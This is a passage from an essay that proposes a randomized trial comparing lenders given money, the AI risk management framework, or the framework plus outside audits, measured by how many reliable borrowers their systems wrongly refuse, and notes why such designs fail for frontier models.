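| Money only | Funds and extra staff for managing AI risk in any way it likes | The effect of spending more on the problem |
| Framework | The same funds and staff, used to apply the AI RMF | Whether the framework adds anything to the money |
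| Framework and audit | The same again, with auditors whom the researchers choose and pay | Whether outside checks add anything to the framework |

Without the money-only group, any improvement could be due to the extra staff. Lenders in that group could get help with the framework after the study, which would give them a reason to take part.

The main outcome would be the share of reliable borrowers that each lender refused. Researchers could collect old applications from people who had since repaid their loans, remove the names, and mix them with the lender's ordinary work. Management would consent to the test, but staff would not know which files were part of it. The model and the underwriters would process the files together, so the result would reflect the system in use. Researchers would also include applications from people who had defaulted, so that a lender could not score well by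 approving everyone.

The study could be done with about 189 lenders. Suppose lenders wrongly refuse 10 per cent of these borrowers on average, and their measured rates have a standard deviation of four percentage points. The researchers would then need about 63 lenders in each of the three groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of two percentage points between two groups. They should count every lender in its original group, even if it abandoned the framework after a month. Otherwise the framework's results would come only from the lenders most committed to it.

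During the study, the researchers could test what staff knew, inspect the documents, and record which launches the lender had stopped or changed. If the framework group produced far more documents than the money-only group but wrongly refused as many people, the framework would have failed at the decision stage. If wrongful refusals fell only in the audited group, that would be good evidence that the framework needs an outside check to work.

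Congress could create a similar comparison at lower cost. The House bill that would require federal agencies to use the AI RMF could apply to a randomly chosen half of them at first and to the rest two years later.

Neither design would work for the most dangerous systems. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, too few to divide into groups, and researchers cannot wait for catastrophes to happen so that they can count them. They could compare near-misses at each developer before and after it adopted a new practice, but a developer that started looking harder for near-misses would record more of them and could seem to have become less safe.
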